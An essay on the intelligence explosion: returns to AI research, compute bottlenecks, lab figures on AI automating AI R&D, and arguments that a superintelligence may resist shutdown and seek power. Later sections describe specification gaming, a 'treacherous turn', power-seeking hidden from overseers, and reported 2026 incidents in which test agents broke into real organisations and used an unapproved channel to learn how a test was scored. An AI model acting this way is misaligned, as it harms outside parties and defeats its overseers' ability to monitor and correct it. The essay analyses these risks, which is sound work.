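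To estimate r for software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in several areas of computing. Forethought reports their central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Computer vision is the closest of these to frontier AI, and its 90% range was 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

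Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures in both directions. The estimates mostly cover training efficiency, so they leave out improvements that developers make after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Each of these might double r, which raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and the model holds compute fixed, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements, and the resulting range does not settle the main question. In the example above, it runs from 341 years to thirteen months.

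*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on later, higher estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times its present rate within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's argument.

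Ho and Whitfill were themselves more cautious. According to a summary of their 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they thought the debate rested on weak data and badly specified models. They found the evidence for high returns suggestive but very uncertain, and wanted targeted experiments to settle the question.

Even the basic measurements are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. The estimates range from a factor of 1.5, for training small models, to a factor of 10, for all improvements together. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be 0.4 with the lowest estimate of progress, 1.2 with a threefold yearly gain, and 2.5 with the highest estimate. If research effort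 instead grew as fast as the supply of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the threefold gain would imply an r of only 0.9. The companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

An r above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if software that is 1% better does 1% more research. Cunningham and colleagues treat that as something to measure, so their condition multiplies r by two more numbers: the percentage gain in AI ability from a 1% gain in efficiency, and the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in ability. The product has to be above 1. If r is 1.4 but a 1% improvement in software yields only 0.6% more research effort, the product is 0.84, and progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues do not think AI development meets the condition yet.

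### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A shortage of compute could easily cause such a shortfall. AI researchers need to think, but they also need to train models to test their ideas. Automation makes the thinking abundant but doesn't add computers to run the experiments.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for 1,000 experiments a month, and AI then gives it a million researchers but no more compute. If every advance needs its own experiment and nobody can choose experiments any better than before, the million researchers will make no more progress than the 1,000 did. But if careful thought can replace experiments, for instance by picking out the best ideas or catching mistakes before a test, output might rise several hundredfold.

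Economists express the difference as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how well one input can stand in for another. At zero it can't stand in at all. Below 1, a fixed supply of one input eventually puts a ceiling on output, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. The table applies the usual formula to the thousandfold case, giving researchers and compute equal weight:

| σ | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
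|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

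Whitfill and Wu then counted compute differently. What works in a small model may fail in a large one, so perhaps a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the frontier models of its time. Those models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers could replace such experiments, the companies would probably have shifted spending towards researchers, who had become relatively cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

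The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, suggest that compute is hardly a bottleneck if the relevant unit is a computation, but an almost complete one if the unit is a near-frontier experiment. Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two.

Their data could not have settled it anyway. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which, as they acknowledge, could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate isn't very firm either. It fell to 0.893 when they calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this result is below the dividing line of 1. Even so, a σ just below 1 still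 puts the ceiling very high, so researchers could get a great deal done before they reached it.

Forethought answers the compute objection partly by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be close to the scale of frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithmic advance makes research runs and frontier training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so a company with the same amount of compute can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

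Extrapolating from small experiments to large ones is a more promising answer. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate lets researchers learn more from each experiment, but it does not affect whether an explosion occurs. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is a serious possibility, also call the evidence on compute mixed and expect that only more data will settle the matter.

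### Unautomated tasks, training time and data

The growth model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those tasks will eventually limit how fast research can go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. Running more copies of today's systems would do little to speed up a task that none of them can perform. The paper's model leaves out compute bottlenecks, so even a favourable result would not answer the objection about experiments.

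Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Progress speeds up at first but then, as with Thorstad's bottlenecks, stalls until someone improves the other algorithm. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

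Training time also slows growth, much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needs one, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the researchers think. Forethought suggests that companies would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger model. Developers can also improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues accept that such workarounds exist but say it is unclear how much they can help.

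Data may be a tighter limit in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from whether their own attempts succeed. Much of AI research gives similarly quick feedback, but biology often depends on slow and expensive experiments. As a result, what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the ones that help improve algorithms, could accelerate while the abilities that affect the wider economy improve much more slowly.

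### How far software could improve

If r starts above 1 and none of these obstacles stops the process, the total gain depends on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Forethought argues that those limits are probably well above human level. It expects developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient.

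In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a version of the growth model many times, with random values for the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research and the distance to the limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These forecasts are much more moderate than Yudkowsky's "foom", though three years of progress in one would still leave governments and companies very little time to react.

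The distance to the limits is the weakest of the three inputs. In an online comment, one author said the estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could go beyond that of the human brain, then having others review their guesses. He agreed that the real uncertainty was far greater than the simulation allowed for, and that it would be fair to give more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also give more weight to the opposite case, in which software reaches its limits soon after AI takes over the research.

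## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

These forecasts concern a future in which AI does all the research that improves AI. AI already does some of this research, and during 2026 the leading companies published figures on how much. People cite those figures for three claims: that AI systems can do research tasks, that they make research faster, and that better AI now speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Good's explosion depends on the third claim, but most of the figures are about the first. A company could have AI write all its code and still not finish its next model any sooner if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

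People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. Two researchers at METR, which tests frontier models, co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a July note for METR (2026), they point out that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, others only when growth becomes faster than exponential, and others only when AI does the whole job alone. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

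### What AI systems do in the laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

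Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the code was originally, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times cheaper. But the comparison with a skilled person suggests that AI is already much better than people at improving something when there is a clear measure of success.

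Another experiment tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

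Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed its models only what came before, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding certain mistakes, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

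OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, some of which may produce nothing useful. People had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Chan and colleagues note that the company's newest model also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

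They also report an index that Anthropic published in September, which comes closer to measuring automation as a whole. The share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the percentages are uncertain. A constant bias would matter less for the rise, which is steep enough to take seriously.

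METR provides the best-known measurement from outside the companies. It finds out how long various tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put the horizon for Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. That was at the upper end of what its existing tasks could measure, because METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. The latest values therefore can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

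### Whether research has become faster

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks, with good reason, that the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor at estimating how much AI helps them, and a 2025 METR study of experienced software developers found that AI had reduced their productivity. The models have improved a lot since then, but technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain.

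In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

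Even an accurate survey would measure how fast people finish their own tasks, which is only part of how fast AI improves. Anthropic found that Claude was producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it also now has much more compute. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agents and code.

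The models themselves have been improving faster. Anthropic says that their time horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, but it is doubtful that AI assistance explains the change. By Anthropic's figures, the time horizon of its models grew more than twentyfold in the year to early 2025, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of the company's code, but only eightfold in the following year, when Claude took over most of the coding. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and doubling from four minutes may be easier than doubling from an hour and a half. Still, these figures don't show progress speeding up when coding agents arrived. The companies were also adding staff and chips throughout, which would have sped up progress even without AI assistance.

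A more direct test would be whether software efficiency is improving faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, but it doesn't show what happened in the last year. Estimates for recent models are also uncertain, because little is known about the compute used for models after 2024. So there is fairly good evidence that AI helps researchers work faster, but much weaker evidence that it has made AI itself improve faster.

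### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes the returns to research, r, equal to 1. With r at 1, progress keeps its pace only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point, and it accelerates if the increase is larger.

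Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. They then attributed the whole fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey to those 16 points, which gives 9% per point. The table applies the same arithmetic to other possible gains:

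| Total gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15% |

The researchers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high. That figure also measures only the productivity of labour, which is one of several inputs to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate in the paper suggests, and labour's contribution matches its share of costs, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. On this evidence, Good's loop is not yet self-sustaining.

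The conclusion is less secure than the table suggests, because 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points made researchers only 30% more productive and the last eight made them three times as productive, the total would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would already be 15% per point. Nobody has measured whether this happened. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

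The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, the paper's highest estimate, and research effort has still only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. At the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 40%. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the agents have become much more valuable to it, but also that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If progress has not sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than the calculation assumes.

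The 4.5-point figure also rests on the assumption that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms have been improving faster for large training runs than for small ones. If some improvements help only on bigger computers, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and gain little until the company had more chips. But perhaps researchers found this kind of algorithm because compute was growing, and would find other kinds if it stopped. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right.

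The calculation also leaves out money. Better models attract customers and investors, who pay for more computers, which make still better models possible. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is self-evidently already at work inside AI companies. They expect it to be slower than the software loop, but it could help sustain an acceleration that software alone would not.

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but say gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They use the same calculation, so their agreement is not a second measurement. Their paper is still useful evidence of what people inside and outside the companies now take seriously. One of its authors, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called in the same month for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating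 its own work*.

Forecasts are more dramatic than the measurements. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple its pace by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic, another of Chan's co-authors, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The forecasting group AI Futures Project went further in November 2026, in its latest update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasts concern different events. Clark's could come true without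 an explosion, because a system that can build its successor unaided might still build one that is only slightly better.

### What would show Good's loop running

The most convincing evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be software efficiency improving faster each year while research staff and compute grew no faster than before. More code, more agents and longer time horizons would not be enough, since all of them could continue even if progress came mostly from compute and spending. Companies could look for such a speedup in efficiency now, but outsiders would need the missing figures on training compute and research spending.

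A company could also measure the gain per point directly by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress after a few months. This would avoid relying on researchers' own sense of how productive they are. If the result stayed well above the threshold for several generations of models, it would be strong evidence that the loop was sustaining itself. A single high result would be weaker evidence, since progress can come in spurts.

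The loop could also begin before anyone notices faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, similar to k in Fermi's reactor. If the number is only slightly above 1, or the development cycles are long, the early effect may be too small to see. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

The length of those cycles is therefore worth watching. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential without this. If each new generation of AI continues to need a training run of several months, the most extreme kind of explosion is not happening. If the gap between generations falls to weeks and then days, while each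 generation improves on the last by at least as much as before, something close to Good's prediction would be under way. Release dates may not reveal this, because companies use new models in their own research before they sell them. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving.

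## Why might an ultraintelligent machine not be docile?

Good's hopes for the ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile enough to explain how to control it. Many later writers think it would not be, unless its builders first solved a hard problem. They argue that a very intelligent machine can have almost any aim, and that most aims give it reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to the aim. They add that the aim people state leaves out much of what people care about, and that if the machine is far more capable than people are, they may be unable to stop it once they notice the mistake.

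*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 2019. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test the compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find one that works. The example is deliberately extreme, but the machine is competently pursuing a good aim.

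### Any aim can go with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first step the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final aim. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a good planner can plan for any end. The cancer machine will learn from its reading that people hate having tumours, but this will change its plans only if its final aim already depends on what people hate.

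The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps anyone who fully grasps a moral truth feels moved by it, but a machine could plan superbly without being able to fully grasp moral truths.

This is a claim about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. Neither version shows which goals the machines people build will actually have. If the thesis is right, though, nobody can rely on greater intelligence alone to make a machine kind.

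### Why most aims favour resistance

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that nearly all advanced AI systems would come to share certain instrumental goals unless their designers took special care. His example was a robot that only wants to play chess, which would resist being unplugged because it could no longer play.

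The same reasoning applies to the cancer machine. It cannot find a cure if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. More computers and laboratories would speed up its search. If people changed its aim to curing malaria, it would do less about cancer, so the change would be a loss by the standard of its present aim.

Bostrom thought keeping the same aim was more fundamental than survival for such machines. Software can copy itself, so one copy's survival matters little if another carries on with the same aim. Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one to replace it. By Bostrom's reasoning, it would not object to a replacement that shared its aim.

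Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek more resources. Once the machine had a cure, it could use more computers to check repeatedly that the cure worked. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the machine would continue unless checking set back another of its goals. Bostrom added that the case for unlimited expansion is weaker when resources are hard to get or when the machine faces rivals of similar power.

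### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

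Suppose the cancer machine can either let people switch it off permanently or carry on and settle in one of three other states. If its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four final states, one to each. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand final states and a thousand different rewards, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments.

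Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. When one choice leads to a set of final states that contains a copy of the set the other choice leads to, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as the second. They also defined the power of a state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

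The proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal. It also gives every shuffling of the rewards equal weight, although designers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both points, and they only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that agents learn in training. But Turner has warned that trained policies do not optimise reward.

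Thorstad shows that counting states establishes little. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going in. So either designers can make machines safe by offering them Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do. The second seems right, and it means that the theorem cannot be used to predict a machine's behaviour.

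A machine has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would frustrate an aim it has for the future. This basic argument does not depend on the theorem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a precise version of it, but not the whole case for catastrophe.

But an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that instrumental goals do not lead to catastrophe without strong further premises. The argument therefore depends heavily on what else the machine cares about. The cancer machine would be dangerous only if it valued a fast cure so highly, or people's safety and freedom so little, that it was willing to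 overpower everyone to get one.

### What the instruction leaves out

People who ask for a cure as quickly as possible also want to stay healthy in the meantime and to have a say in experiments on their bodies. They don't mention this because any human researcher would take it for granted. A machine that optimizes only for speed will give up both for a slightly faster cure.

Adding conditions one at a time may not help much. If people forbid the machine to give anyone a tumour without consent, it might mislead them into consenting. Even trivial aims are hard to state in full. Philosophers often discuss a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count, or paperclips too small to hold any paper.

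Thorstad objects that such stories assume a machine that is given its aim as a short formula and takes it literally. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean, so the literal-minded machine is less plausible than it was in 2012. But the answer mainly shows that the model knows what people want. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can know this without having it as a goal, and the reply is weak evidence of what a system would do if it controlled laboratories.

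The more serious worry is that training produces a goal close to the intended one but not the same. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It acquired this goal because collecting keys had worked well during training, not because its designers had worded an instruction badly.

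Not every wrong aim is dangerous. Thorstad notes that a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten anyone. A dangerous system would have to give too little weight to harming people, or have some other aim strong enough to outweigh that harm. Nobody has shown that training usually produces errors of this kind, but there is also no known way to rule them out.

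### Why people might not be able to stop it

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that watching a machine and correcting it when it misbehaves could backfire. Gaining power often helps a system do well at its task, so people who penalise power-seeking only when they see it may teach the system to seek power discreetly. Omohundro made a related point in a talk about his paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that if a system's goals would be served by changing itself, it will treat any barrier to doing so as another problem to solve.

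A machine with the wrong aims would also have a reason to cooperate while people could still switch it off. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Good's plan to ask the machine how to control it would not protect against this.

This step depends most on how fast and how far machine intelligence grows. If progress is gradual, people will probably see minor failures first and learn from them. If one machine quickly gets far ahead of everyone, people might get at most one chance to correct a serious failure.

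### Drives from evolution

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this view in 2019, arguing that people fear AI because they imagine it has human motives. They said that humans try to dominate one another because evolution made them a competitive social species, and that intelligence alone brings no such drive. Turner and colleagues cite them among the researchers who attribute the worry to anthropomorphism.

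LeCun is probably right that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis implies. By the same reasoning, it does not create kindness either. But the cancer machine could seek control over people without any wish to dominate, if control would help it achieve its aim and it had too little concern for them. So for LeCun's objection to succeed, machines would also have to lack long-range aims that control would serve, or have other aims that reliably outweigh its benefits. Drexler's narrow AI services might lack such long-range aims, but an agent that a company builds to finish long projects on its own is less likely to.

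### From possible to likely

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts much more of the argument. In his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), he agrees that superintelligence is very likely possible and that its path will be hard to predict. But he complains that Bostrom shows only that a disaster could happen, then writes as if it probably would. Goertzel says the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about it. Bostrom claims that a "wide range" of aims lead to the same instrumental goals, without saying whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%.

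Goertzel adds that developers will build a mind, teach it and work with it, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and its descendants will develop from that starting point. He also thinks the literal-minded machine is mainly a problem for designs that maximise a fixed reward. A system that absorbed human values by living among people might be quite different.

Goertzel is right that Bostrom's two theses do not yield a probability, but he does not give one either, and he admits that a system could learn the wrong lessons from people. His own view requires that human teaching reliably produces concern for humans and that this concern lasts as the system changes itself. Today's frontier models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his hopes, but developers also train them by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, which is closer to the design he thinks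 dangerous.

Another of his arguments is less reassuring than he suggests. He thinks that in a contest between superintelligent systems, the winners might be those that made no effort to preserve themselves or their aims and just built the most powerful successors they could. If so, Omohundro was wrong about self-preservation, but any good aims people gave the first machine would probably be lost.

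### Reasoning towards ethics

Petersen offers a more hopeful possibility. He agrees with Bostrom that nobody can write out a complex aim in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its aim is. He thinks it would do this by adjusting its beliefs and goals until they cohere. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so such a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a distinct successor that shares its goals. It would apply the same reasoning to its past and treat its human makers' purposes as part of its own. Those purposes are connected with other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which is at least close to ethics. The cancer machine would work out that people wanted a cure in order to be healthy, and so would not give them tumours.

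A machine might understand its makers' purposes without adopting them, and this is the weak point in the argument. People understand that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that favoured reproduction, yet many use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen also mentions a philosopher's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be "superethical". His case rests on roughly six claims, which would all hold about 30% of the time if they were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true. As an exception, he allows that someone might be able to specify a simple aim exactly, such as making as many as possible of one precisely described paperclip. A machine with that aim would have nothing to learn about what it was for, and Petersen admits that people would be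 in serious trouble. Even by his estimate, Good's 1982 idea of asking the machine about ethics would be more likely to fail than succeed, unless its builders had done something more to give it good aims.

### What current systems have done

Simple AI systems have long found ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end and let go. These cases show that a stated aim can differ from the intended one, but they are weak evidence of danger because neither system could have hurt anyone.

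The incidents of summer 2026 involved much more capable systems. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

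The agents in the OpenAI case seem to have pursued an instrumental goal. They went beyond their authorisation to find out how the scoring worked, which would help them get a good score. They did this without an evolved drive to dominate, which counts against the more reassuring reading of LeCun's argument. But the test had asked them to hack, so they did not start hacking in the middle of harmless work. In Anthropic's case, people had set up the tests wrongly. Attacking a company to learn about a scoring system is also very different from seeking lasting control over people.

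The incidents also show that the people overseeing AI agents may discover an attack only after it has ended. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI was then able to act against the agents.

Thorstad wrote in a June paper that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal came close to the degree needed for catastrophe, and that many cases involved very simple systems. The July incidents weaken only the second point.

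It is hard to say what this implies for a machine far more capable than people. Greater ability might help it understand what its instructions leave out, as Thorstad expects, or help it hide what it is doing. Goertzel proposes experimenting on AI systems below human level to learn when treacherous turns happen. This is a sensible way to learn about those systems, but a machine that cooperates only while people can stop it would behave well in every test they could safely run.

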